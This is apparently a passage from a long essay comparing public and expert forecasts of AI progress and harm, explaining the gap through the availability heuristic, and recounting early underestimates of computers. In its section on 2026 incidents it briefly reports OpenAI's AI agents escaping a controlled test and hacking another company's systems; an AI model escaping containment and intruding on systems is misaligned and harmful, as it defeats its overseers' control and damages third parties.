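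A later study surveyed experts and the public at the same time. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would exist that could perceive and feel from its own point of view. Both groups gave 2050 as the median year by which this was as likely as not, and their forecasts as a whole did not differ significantly. The public did give a higher chance that it would never happen, with a median of 25 percent against the researchers' 10. Because the survey asked about feeling rather than competence, it provides little evidence about forecasts for jobs or mathematics. But it is another case in which the public's expectations did not lag behind those of specialists.

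The people whose forecasts for poker were late thus did not give late forecasts for human-level AI. One possible reason is that experts and the public both have little evidence about such a vague and distant milestone, so both name a round date a few decades away. Experts can make more use of what they know when the questions are more exact and concern the next few years.

### How fast, and with what effect

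The Forecasting Research Institute has asked such questions since June 2025 in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The public sample has about 1,400 members, most of whom had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, which can correct for traits such as age but not for this unusual engagement. If these people follow the news more closely than most, the real gap between experts and the public may be wider than the one LEAP measures.

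In the first three rounds of questions, the public's median forecast implied less AI progress than the experts' in 71 percent of comparisons and more in 21 percent, with no clear difference in the rest. The table gives some of these forecasts, along with two on software tasks from a later round, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes. Those two use a measure called the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, here 80 percent.

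| Forecast | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| US working hours that generative AI assists, 2030 | 10% | 18% |
| US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles, 2030 | 12% | 20% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, 2030 | 50% | 75% |
| Share of new-drug sales from drugs AI discovered, 2040 | 15% | 25% |
| Chance that AI's impact by 2040 at least equals that of electricity or cars | 43% | 63% |
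| Longest time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Year in which the time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2037 | 2030 |

The public expects AI to advance, though less than experts do. LEAP told respondents that generative AI assisted 2 percent of working hours in late 2024, so the public's forecast of 10 percent implies a fivefold rise in about six years. A revised estimate later put the starting figure at about 4 percent. The two groups' forecasts also overlap heavily. If one picks an expert and a member of the public at random, the expert is only 16 percent more likely than chance to predict faster progress.

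Murphy and colleagues checked whether the gap came from people who answered carelessly. They compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group consistently expected more progress than the other. Careless answers therefore don't seem to explain the gap.

The public and the experts nearly agree in their forecasts for software tasks at the end of 2026, but their forecasts for when AI will reach the eight-hour horizon are seven years apart. Superforecasters named 2028, earlier than either group. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, which implied a doubling in about eight months from 1.5 hours when the survey began in April. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, so the public's two medians imply one doubling every seven or eight years after 2026. The two medians may have come from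 different people, so it is possible that no single respondent held both views. Yet as a group, the public seems to have expected a fast year and then near-stagnation, even though nothing in the figures it was given suggested that pattern.

The public has also changed its mind less. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, the institute asked respondents to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The public's average rose by 0.07 points to 7.25, the experts' by 0.20 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39 to 7.89. The superforecasters started about midway between the public and the experts and ended close to the experts. Their track record gives some reason to think that the evidence from those months justified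 a larger change than the public made, though this can't be confirmed until 2040.

The public sometimes expects more of AI than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a late 2025 survey round that asked when at least three companies with no more than five employees would each claim a value of $10 billion. The public's median answer was 2031, a year before the experts' and two years before the superforecasters'. In an older YouGov poll, 43 percent of Americans expected AI to be the most revolutionary technology of the next hundred years, while 30 percent chose the internet. A person may therefore expect a great deal of AI in general but only a modest score on a mathematics test.

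*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) suggests an even smaller gap between the public and experts. Its survey covered economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, and the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. Views varied more within groups than between them.

Part of that agreement may come from the wording of the scenarios. Karger and colleagues offered three for 2030, describing slow, moderate and rapid progress, much like those LEAP had used the year before. Critics of LEAP objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected less progress had no option that matched their view. One of LEAP's researchers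 replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

Another complaint was that LEAP had asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, but had reported their average answer for rapid progress, 23 percent, as the chance of rapid progress. These are different quantities. An expert who thought rapid progress slightly more likely than not, and expected every panelist to choose it if it happened, could answer either 51 percent or 100 percent. The institute accepted the point and changed its text. The dispute doesn't affect the forecasts in the table, which come from other questions, or the results of Karger and colleagues, who asked for probabilities directly.

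### How the forecasts have turned out

All these comparisons use expert opinion as the standard, but experts have misjudged AI too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of 172 questions that events had settled by 2025.

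Four of the settled questions concerned AI benchmarks, standard tests researchers use to compare models. Language models did much better than most forecasters had expected on MATH, a set of competition problems, on MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, and on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. In July 2025 AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. On average, superforecasters had given the four outcomes a 9.7 percent chance and experts 24.6 percent.

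These four questions are not independent. Three concern language models and two concern mathematics, so one unexpected improvement could have upset all the forecasts at once. Still, the forecasts missed in the same direction each time, and the pattern has continued since. In LEAP's round of late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of the problems in a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three. The median expert's forecast for 2026 was therefore about three problems too low, which is a real error but a smaller one than it seems when described as a five-year forecast that came true within months.

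The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. So these forecasters had no general tendency to underestimate technology. They may have known too little about what was happening in each field, or they may have been slow to see that software can improve in months while a chemical plant takes years to build, but two kinds of technology are too few to tell which.

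The tournament's organisers also asked a sample of educated members of the public for forecasts. On the settled questions, they were as accurate as a participant at about the 3rd percentile of the experts and superforecasters. But individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

LEAP's forecasts for FrontierMath offer a more recent check. Murphy and colleagues counted a score of 90 percent or more as saturation, meaning the test is too easy to be useful. For the end of 2030, 23 percent of the experts and 6 percent of the public gave a median forecast that high. The question covered Tiers 1 to 3 and excluded Tier 4, the hardest. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI,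 which runs the benchmark, declared that tier saturated.

This does not formally settle LEAP's question, because it concerns a different set of problems. The problems have also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected edition that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the low forecasts of 2025 may have been reasonable for a test that marked correct answers as wrong. But the public's median forecast for 2030 was a score of 50 percent, and a system that solves nearly all of the hardest problems is unlikely to fail half of the easier ones. On this measure, both the public and most experts expected too little.

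AI has already exceeded one of the public's forecasts. On 8 May 2026, three days before LEAP's survey on software tasks closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80 percent success. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours. The experts' and superforecasters' medians, 3.4 and 3.5 hours, were still higher than METR's measurement, with more than seven months of the year left.

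Almost all the forecasts that can be checked so far are about test scores. The public's forecasts of working hours, robot taxis and new drugs are for 2030 or 2040, and the outcomes will depend on employers, regulators and hospitals as well as on AI. Forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks could still overestimate adoption, as they did with hydrogen.

### How much harm

The public is worried about the dangers of AI, so it is not merely complacent. AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Majorities in both parties said too fast, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults also said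 it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

A week earlier, CBS News and YouGov had surveyed 2,051 adults. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use AI to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Very few wanted to stop AI altogether. Most wanted to slow it down but also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, and it would be hard to do both.

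The polls came just after the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slower pace. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster* reports that 39 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month saw AI as bad for society, the highest share since March. Some of the worry may fade with the news, but it began earlier. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent.

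The share of people who say they fear that AI could end humanity depends heavily on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Americans are concerned about a possible threat to human survival. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from about the same time, 33 percent said there was a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A person can consistently be concerned without thinking the risk is high, since even a small risk of extinction is a reason for concern.

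The format of a question can matter even more when researchers ask for a number. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median answer for the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered with a percentage. When the question asked for odds of one in some number, with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was one in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. Most people evidently have no settled figure for such an event, and a single poll cannot show whether they put the risk too low or too high.

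In May and June 2026, LEAP asked how likely AI was to cause a more limited disaster by the end of 2050, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives median forecasts of 35 percent for the public, 62 percent for experts and 70 percent for superforecasters. The public tells pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but it thought a major accident or attack about half as likely as the experts did.

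The experts' own estimates for a far larger catastrophe, one that kills more than a tenth of humanity, were much lower and depended on the speed of AI progress. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress by 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Someone who expects slow progress therefore has a reason to think such a catastrophe is less likely, which makes the public's worry look even stranger.

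### Why people can expect less and worry more

People who expect slower progress in AI than experts do may still say it is developing too fast, partly because they are comparing its speed with the speed they would like. For example, a woman may think AI will not be able to do a programmer's full day of work until 2037, later than an expert would predict, but want it to take until 2060 so that schools, courts and employers can prepare.

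Many of the harms that people fear most could also happen with little further progress in AI. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. With the AI of 2026, an employer can dismiss staff and a student can stop thinking for himself. These harms depend mainly on how people will use AI, and somebody who knows little about benchmarks may judge that as well as an engineer can.

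The public also expects less good to come of AI. In LEAP's spring survey, 42 percent of the public predicted that AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years would be positive, against 57.5 percent of experts and almost 70 percent of superforecasters. Some 73 percent of experts but only 49 percent of the public thought AI would make people better at solving problems, though roughly two thirds of each group expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships. Experts thus expect both more disasters and more benefits than the public does. Someone who sees a one-in-three chance of a serious accident and few benefits has a better reason to object to AI than someone who sees a two-in-three chance but hopes for cures for disease.

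Distrust may add to the worry, since a risk looks worse when nobody seems to be in charge of it. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports on a May poll in which two thirds of respondents expected government policy to fail to ensure appropriate use. Those respondents were especially likely to think that AI would lead to job losses. The poll can't show whether distrust makes people expect job losses or the other way round.

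Unfamiliarity does not fully explain the public's worry about AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI in August 2026, as did 48 percent of those who used it every day.

Young adults most clearly combine low expectations of AI with strong worry about it. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 21 percent of Americans under 30 said they never used AI, compared with 41 percent of those 65 and older. Yet fewer of the young thought that in ten years AI would be better than professionals at translation (43 percent, against 65 percent of the oldest group) or at diagnosing illness (26 percent, against 37 percent). In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll a year later, 65 percent of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. Gallup (2026)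 also found that Americans' views of AI had worsened after improving for two years, most of all among young adults.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,800 Russians in early November 2026, in which about 59 percent said the fear that AI could escape human control was justified. The oldest were the most worried, with 68 percent of people over 60 saying so, compared with 49 percent of those under 30. The Russian question was about losing control and the American one about society in general, so the two polls may have picked up different worries, which for young Americans may include getting a first job.

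## Availability: judging by what comes easily to mind

The public expects slower progress in AI than experts do, yet it worries about the harm. The availability heuristic could explain both, because people who rely on it overestimate how common or likely something is when it comes easily to mind, and underestimate it when it doesn't. To make the judgment, they search their memory for examples, or try to imagine one if they remember none. They then base their answer on how easy this was, usually without noticing.

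The shortcut often works because people encounter common things more often and recall them faster. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall, such as fame, recent news, or the way memory stores words.

### Letters and famous names

Tversky and Kahneman named the heuristic in *Availability: A Heuristic for Judging Frequency and Probability* (1973). They asked 152 people about five consonants, including R, that appear more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first. Of the 152, 105 thought the first position was more common for most of the five letters. In Yudkowsky's example, words that begin with R, such as "rope", come to mind more readily than words with R as the third letter, such as "park".

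This famous result is weaker than it looks. Tversky and Kahneman deliberately chose letters for which the shortcut fails, but 12 of the 20 English consonants are more common in first position, so a person who always answered "first" would be right for most consonants. In *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased Due to Availability?* (1998), Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters on German speakers. Participants' estimates roughly followed the true frequencies but understated the difference between common and rare letters, and availability did not explain the errors.

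Another experiment in the 1973 paper has held up better. Participants heard a list of 39 names, for example 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women, and then said whether it contained more men or more women. Of 99 people, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Stuart McKelvie found the same effect in 1997. But when other participants in the 1973 experiment wrote down the names they remembered, they also recalled more of the famous ones, about 12 against 8. So the people who compared the numbers of men and women may have counted the names they could recall, rather than judging by how easily the names came to mind.

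In *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991), Norbert Schwarz and colleagues tested whether people judge by how many examples they recall or by how easily they recall them. They asked some participants to describe six occasions on which they had behaved assertively, which is easy, and others to describe twelve, which is hard. Everyone then rated their own assertiveness. Those who described six rated themselves higher, at 6.3 against 5.2 on a ten-point scale, even though they had recalled fewer examples. The result reversed when participants described unassertive behaviour, apparently because those who struggled to find twelve cases concluded that they couldn't be very timid. In a further experiment, participants listened to music that supposedly made remembering easier or harder. Those who could blame the music for their difficulty no longer took it as evidence about themselves.

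Evan Weingarten and Wesley Hutchinson pooled 263 studies of this kind in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (2018). They found a medium-sized effect, but also signs that researchers had left failed experiments unpublished. Correcting for this shrank the effect by up to a third, so it seems real but smaller than the early studies suggested. The feeling of ease explained only a third to a half of the remaining effect. The rest may come from the examples themselves, since the eleventh and twelfth that a person finds are probably less convincing than the first six.

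### Causes of death and the news

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to compare pairs of causes of death. Participants said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. According to Yudkowsky, they greatly overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought that murder killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer, and that accidents killed as many as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many.

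A comment under Yudkowsky's *Availability* (2007), by a reader who went back to the paper, gives figures that make the public look better. On average, the students estimated the ratio of deaths from disease to deaths from accidents at only 1.6, but the League members estimated it at 11.6, not far from the true 15.4. (The comment inverts the ratio, but it also reports that most people in both groups chose disease.) Participants were generally bad at picking the more common cause only when it was less than twice as common as the other. They still made some striking mistakes. The students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed about 20 times as many.

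People overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones, but availability isn't needed to explain this general pattern. The number of Americans who die of each cause ranges from a handful a year to well over a million, and anyone with only a rough idea of the figures will guess too close to the middle, even if their memory is unbiased. Availability is a better explanation for particular errors, such as believing that tornadoes kill more people than asthma, because a tornado makes the news and an asthma attack rarely does.

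In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic counted the deaths that two American newspapers reported. Yudkowsky gives correlations of .85 and .89 between the papers' selective reporting and people's errors in judging how likely different causes of death are. These correlations are very high, but they can't show that the newspapers caused the errors, because editors may print more about the deaths that their readers already fear.

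People also learn about danger from those around them. Thorsten Pachur, Ralph Hertwig and Florian Steinmann compared several explanations in *How Do People Judge Risks* (2012) and found that students' judgments best matched the number of cases they could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances. Such a sample can mislead even when it is accurate. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay notes that accidents were the leading cause of death among Americans up to the age of 34 in 2003, so a student who thinks first of accidents may be right about his own generation. Many people know someone whose work AI has changed, but presumably few know a victim of an AI system that acted on its own, so they have to judge that kind of harm from the news or their imagination.

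### The worst flood so far

In 1962 Robert Kates found that people living on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience", a phrase Yudkowsky quotes. They worried only about losses up to those of the worst flood they had recently lived through. Many also refused flood insurance even when the government subsidised it heavily. In 1978 Ian Burton and colleagues reported that dams and levees made floods less frequent, but that people then took fewer precautions. Each flood that did come caused so much more damage that the average yearly loss rose.

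Neither finding necessarily shows a bias. Some householders may not know that the insurance is cheap for the risk. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay points out that damage rises behind a dam because people build on the newly protected land. If the houses and farms are worth more than the occasional flood destroys, building there is sensible. The higher losses are evidence of misjudgment only if the residents would have stayed away or prepared better had they known the true risk.

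Even a perfect memory can mislead about rare disasters, because a person's experience may be too short to include one. Yudkowsky describes an investment that earns $10 with 98 percent probability and loses $1,000 with 2 percent probability. On average it loses $10.20 a round (0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $1,000 = −$10.20). But the chance of 30 rounds without a loss is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent, so most holders will have seen only gains by then. He also mentions a real trader who went six years without a bad quarter, made almost $80 million, and then lost $300 million at once.

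This helps to reconcile the flood studies with the study of deaths, where people overestimated rare events. A newspaper reader in Oregon hears about tornadoes in Kansas and murders in New York, so he can recall many events that have never happened near him. But no newspaper can report a flood larger than any so far. People who judge by what comes easily to mind should therefore be too afraid of rare events they hear about, and not afraid enough of those that no one has seen. Human extinction is the extreme case. Yudkowsky cites the Toba eruption of roughly 75,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to a few thousand people, though scientists dispute this. It happened long before writing existed, so it doesn't make extinction come to mind more easily.

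### Events that have never happened

When people can't recall examples of an event, they must construct them. How easily they can do this is the event's imaginability. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated its effect in 1973 by asking people to estimate how many different committees of two, or of eight, can be formed from ten people. The answer is 45 in both cases, because choosing eight people to include is the same as choosing two to leave out. The median guesses were 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. Different pairs are easy to picture, while any two committees of eight share most of their members and are hard to tell apart.

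In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked some participants to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than the other group did. Carroll found a similar effect when students imagined a good or a bad season for their university's football team.

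People who imagine a victory also tend to think of reasons for it, and those reasons may be what makes it seem more likely. Ariel Levi and John Pryor tested the image and the reasons separately before a 1984 debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. Participants who imagined reasons why a candidate would win changed their estimates of his chances, but those who only pictured him winning did not. If this holds generally, picturing a disaster affects how likely people think it is less than imagining how it could happen.

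In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested how difficulty imagining an event affects how likely it seems. They told 120 students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Its symptoms were either easy to picture (such as low energy, muscle aches and headaches) or hard to picture (a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver). Some students only read the description, while others also imagined having the disease. Compared with students who only read about the same symptoms, those who imagined the easy ones thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to catch it.

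Derek Koehler's 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, found that people who imagine or explain an outcome generally become more confident that it will occur. There is much less evidence that people become less confident when they try to imagine an outcome and fail, which is the effect that would explain why they dismiss an unfamiliar danger. An experiment with 120 students and a made-up illness can show that such a drop in confidence is possible, but not how large it would be for a technology that people read about every day. Most of these studies also date from before psychologists routinely registered their plans in advance and used large samples.

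A study of insurance shows how the ease of picturing an event can distort even simple comparisons. Yudkowsky reports that Eric Johnson and colleagues (1993) asked business students who were about to travel to Bangkok how much they would pay for cover against terrorism. One group offered an average of $17.19 for cover on the flight home. A second group offered $13.90 for both flights, and a third only $7.44 for the entire trip, even though that includes the flight home. A bomb on a particular plane is apparently easier to picture than terrorism at some point during a trip.

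### What films do to judged risk

People can fear a danger without remembering an example of it. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports a May 2023 poll in which most Americans believed that AI could threaten civilization. Decades of films about rebellious robots have made this danger easy to picture, so availability may have inflated the fear. But the poll doesn't show that films were the reason. ChatGPT was then six months old, and many researchers had signed an open letter that spring calling for a pause in AI development, so respondents may have been reacting to the news.

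The evidence on fiction in general points to a small effect. In *Living with Television* (1976), George Gerbner and Larry Gross reported that people who watched a lot of television, where murders are common, gave higher estimates of real violence than light viewers did. Michael Morgan and James Shanahan (1997) combined two decades of such studies and found an average correlation of only about .09, so viewing accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in people's answers. L. J. Shrum and colleagues (1998) found that the link disappeared when they first had participants think about how much television they watched. People seem to use fictional examples without remembering where they came from, and can correct for this when reminded. Most people probably recognize a robot uprising as something from films without a reminder.

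A film can even make a danger seem less likely. Thomas Lowe and colleagues, in *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006), questioned British cinema-goers before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which climate change freezes the northern hemisphere within days. After the film, viewers were more concerned about climate change but less likely to believe that it would cause extreme events. Perhaps seeing such events in a film made them think of them as entertainment. Films about AI could have the same two effects, which would fit with the public saying it is worried about AI but putting the chance of an AI disaster lower than experts do.

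Films can also draw attention to the wrong version of a risk. Yudkowsky cites Schneier's complaint that the US government guarded particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorism, which took money from emergency services that could respond to any disaster. A person who pictures AI danger as an army of robots may feel safe because there are none in sight, even though a computer program can break into a hospital's network without a body.

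### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. If people judge danger by the examples they remember, this real one should have worsened their view of AI. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos had been asking Americans since March to describe AI's current impact on society, so their polls allow a rough before-and-after comparison.

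In May, Ipsos (2026) found that 35 percent called the impact negative and 10 percent called it positive. In June, it found 34 percent negative and 11 percent positive. The Straits Times reports that the negative share was 36 percent in August and 39 percent in the poll that ended on 20 September, while the positive share was again 11 percent.

The 3-point rise from August to September is too small to count as a finding. Each poll of about 1,270 people has a margin of error of about 2.8 points. The difference between two polls combines the error of both, so its margin is about √2 × 2.8, or 4 points. With about 2,000 people in each poll, the same rise would just have reached the usual threshold for significance. The 5-point rise from June to September exceeds 4 points, but it compares the lowest available figure with the highest, and such comparisons will sometimes show a "significant" difference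 by chance.

Even a clear rise could have had several causes. In the weeks before the September poll, a researcher publicly left Anthropic over the danger of extinction, and leading AI companies called for a slowdown. The Straits Times reports that 69 percent of respondents had followed the news of that call. They may have changed their minds because experts gave a warning rather than because they remembered a vivid event. The poll has no comparison group of Americans who had heard about the escape but not the warnings.

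The question is also a poor match for the theory, whose clearest predictions are about how likely people think particular events are. Respondents were asked about AI's effect on society today, and may have been thinking about school essays, electricity bills or layoffs. In May and June more than half of them chose "mix of positive and negative", and someone who was shocked by the hacking but likes her AI translator could choose it again in September.

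The incidents also had limited room to create new worry. CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* reports that 73 percent of Americans were already worried about the increased use of AI in early June, up from 68 percent in 2023. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, found more negative than positive views in every survey he compared, however the pollsters worded the question.

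The flood studies suggest that the escape could either raise fear or limit it. People might treat it as proof that AI can get out of control, or they might assume that the worst outcome is about a week of trouble for some companies before engineers fix the problem. Availability could explain either reaction afterwards. A fairer test would ask the same people, before and after an incident, to estimate the likelihood of another hacking attack by AI and of an unrelated harm, such as AI helping someone make a weapon. The heuristic predicts a larger rise for hacking. Hacking did top the list of high risks in the October poll that The Pulse of NH reported, but no one asked the question before the summer, and hacking may be the most likely item on the list.

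### Would people in 1945 have believed it?

Some people who write about AI risk apply the idea to whole generations. Someone who was 50 in 1945 had lived through two world wars, the fall of centuries-old empires, the rise of Communism, and the spread of cars and radio. They argue that such a person could easily believe that machines might soon overturn the world again, while a 50-year-old American today has mostly seen changes on screens and so assumes that the future will resemble the present.

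Economists have found a similar lasting effect in investing. In *Depression Babies* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used more than four decades of American surveys and found that people who had lived through low stock market returns were more pessimistic about future returns and bought fewer shares. Everyone could look up the same historical prices, but people gave extra weight to the years they had lived through, especially the recent ones.

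The historical examples are less convincing. Supporters of the argument cite Churchill as a politician who took technology seriously, but he was pressing the Royal Navy to switch from coal to oil before the First World War began, so the upheavals of 1914 to 1945 can't explain his foresight. Rutherford had lived through that war when he dismissed nuclear energy in 1933, and Fermi had grown up during it. Americans who are 50 today have also lived through upheaval, including the end of the Soviet Union, the attacks of 11 September 2001, the financial crash of 2008 and a pandemic that closed schools and offices around the world.

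If living through upheaval makes people more willing to believe that more will come, the gap between old and young should vary with a country's history. In the Russian poll on losing control of AI, people over 60, who were adults when the Soviet Union collapsed, were much more worried than people under 30. In the American poll, young people were more pessimistic than older people. This fits the argument, but the two polls asked different questions, and the generations differ in many ways besides the history they remember.

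The argument also assumes that experience of one kind of upheaval makes every other kind easier to believe. Malmendier and Nagel found a narrower effect, in which bad years for shares or bonds put people off that particular type of investment. By that standard, someone who had survived two world wars would have been quick to expect a third, but not necessarily a machine that could think.

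## Why future computers were hard to imagine

People usually imagine a machine that nobody has built by starting from the nearest thing they know and changing a few of its features. In the 1940s, most people who thought about computers started from the calculating machine, so they overlooked most of what computers later did.

### Animals from other planets

The psychologist Thomas Ward studied this habit in *Structured Imagination* (1994). He asked students to invent and draw animals that might live on a distant planet. Most of the creatures had eyes, legs, and symmetrical left and right halves, even when he asked students to use their wildest imagination. When he said the creature had feathers, students who reported thinking of birds were more likely than the others to add more birdlike features. Ward and a colleague later told students to make the creatures wildly different from anything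 on Earth, with similar results.

Ward's group then tested which animals people start from. They asked 30 students to list the first 20 animals that came to mind, and 71 others to draw an alien and explain what had influenced them. Forty-five of the 71 named particular Earth animals, which tended to be ones that many of the first group had listed. Only 19 percent of the explanations mentioned influences such as science fiction. So availability seems to affect what people can imagine as well as what they think is likely, because the example that comes to mind first becomes the model for the new thing.

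A student who draws an alien with four legs isn't predicting that aliens have four legs, and eyes would be useful on any planet with light. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* also criticises such experiments because the task reminds people of familiar examples, such as a dog when they hear "animal". That is a fair objection to using the results to measure imagination in general, but it matters less for computers, because the word "computer" also reminded people of something familiar.

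### How many computers did Britain need?

Before 1940, a "computer" was a clerk with a hand calculating machine who worked out wages, insurance tables and the positions of stars (Lavington, *Early British Computers*, 1980). The first electronic computers were meant to do this work faster (Ahmed, *Cambridge Computing*, 2013). It seemed natural to estimate how many computers a country needed by dividing the amount of calculation to be done by the amount one machine could do.

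According to the University of Manchester's *The Manchester Universal Electronic Computer*, a clerk with a desk machine could multiply about 500 pairs of ten-digit numbers in a working day, and the Ferranti company's computer could do about the same work in two seconds. An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds, so one computer could replace 14,400 clerks, and three could replace more than 43,000, probably more than Britain employed to multiply long numbers all day. In 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and head of the National Physical Laboratory, thought it "very possible" that a single machine would be enough for the whole country, according to Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015).

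Douglas Hartree, a physicist who had built Britain's first differential analysers (mechanical machines for solving equations), reportedly reached a similar answer. In Aldermary's *Vannevar Bush, Douglas Hartree, Jack Howlett*, a visitor recalls Hartree saying that three computers then under construction in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester could do all the calculations the country would ever need, and that nobody else would need a machine or be able to afford one. The visitor was apparently Vivian Bowden, whose job was to sell computers for Ferranti and who published the story about twenty years later. LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree* dates the estimate to 1950 and words it differently, adding that Hartree supposed Scotland ought to have a machine too. The two versions agree in substance, but Hartree's exact words are uncertain.

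Hartree's arithmetic was reasonable, but he assumed the amount of calculation would stay fixed. People had been doing only the calculations that were worth a clerk's wages. Once a multiplication cost almost nothing, they could do millions more, for example to forecast tomorrow's weather from today's. Much of the later demand had nothing to do with calculation as Hartree understood it. Hartree wasn't hostile to new uses, though. The catering company Lyons built LEO, the first computer for business work, from a Cambridge design, and its computer business later named its headquarters after him in recognition of his contribution.

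### Aiken's amazing coincidence

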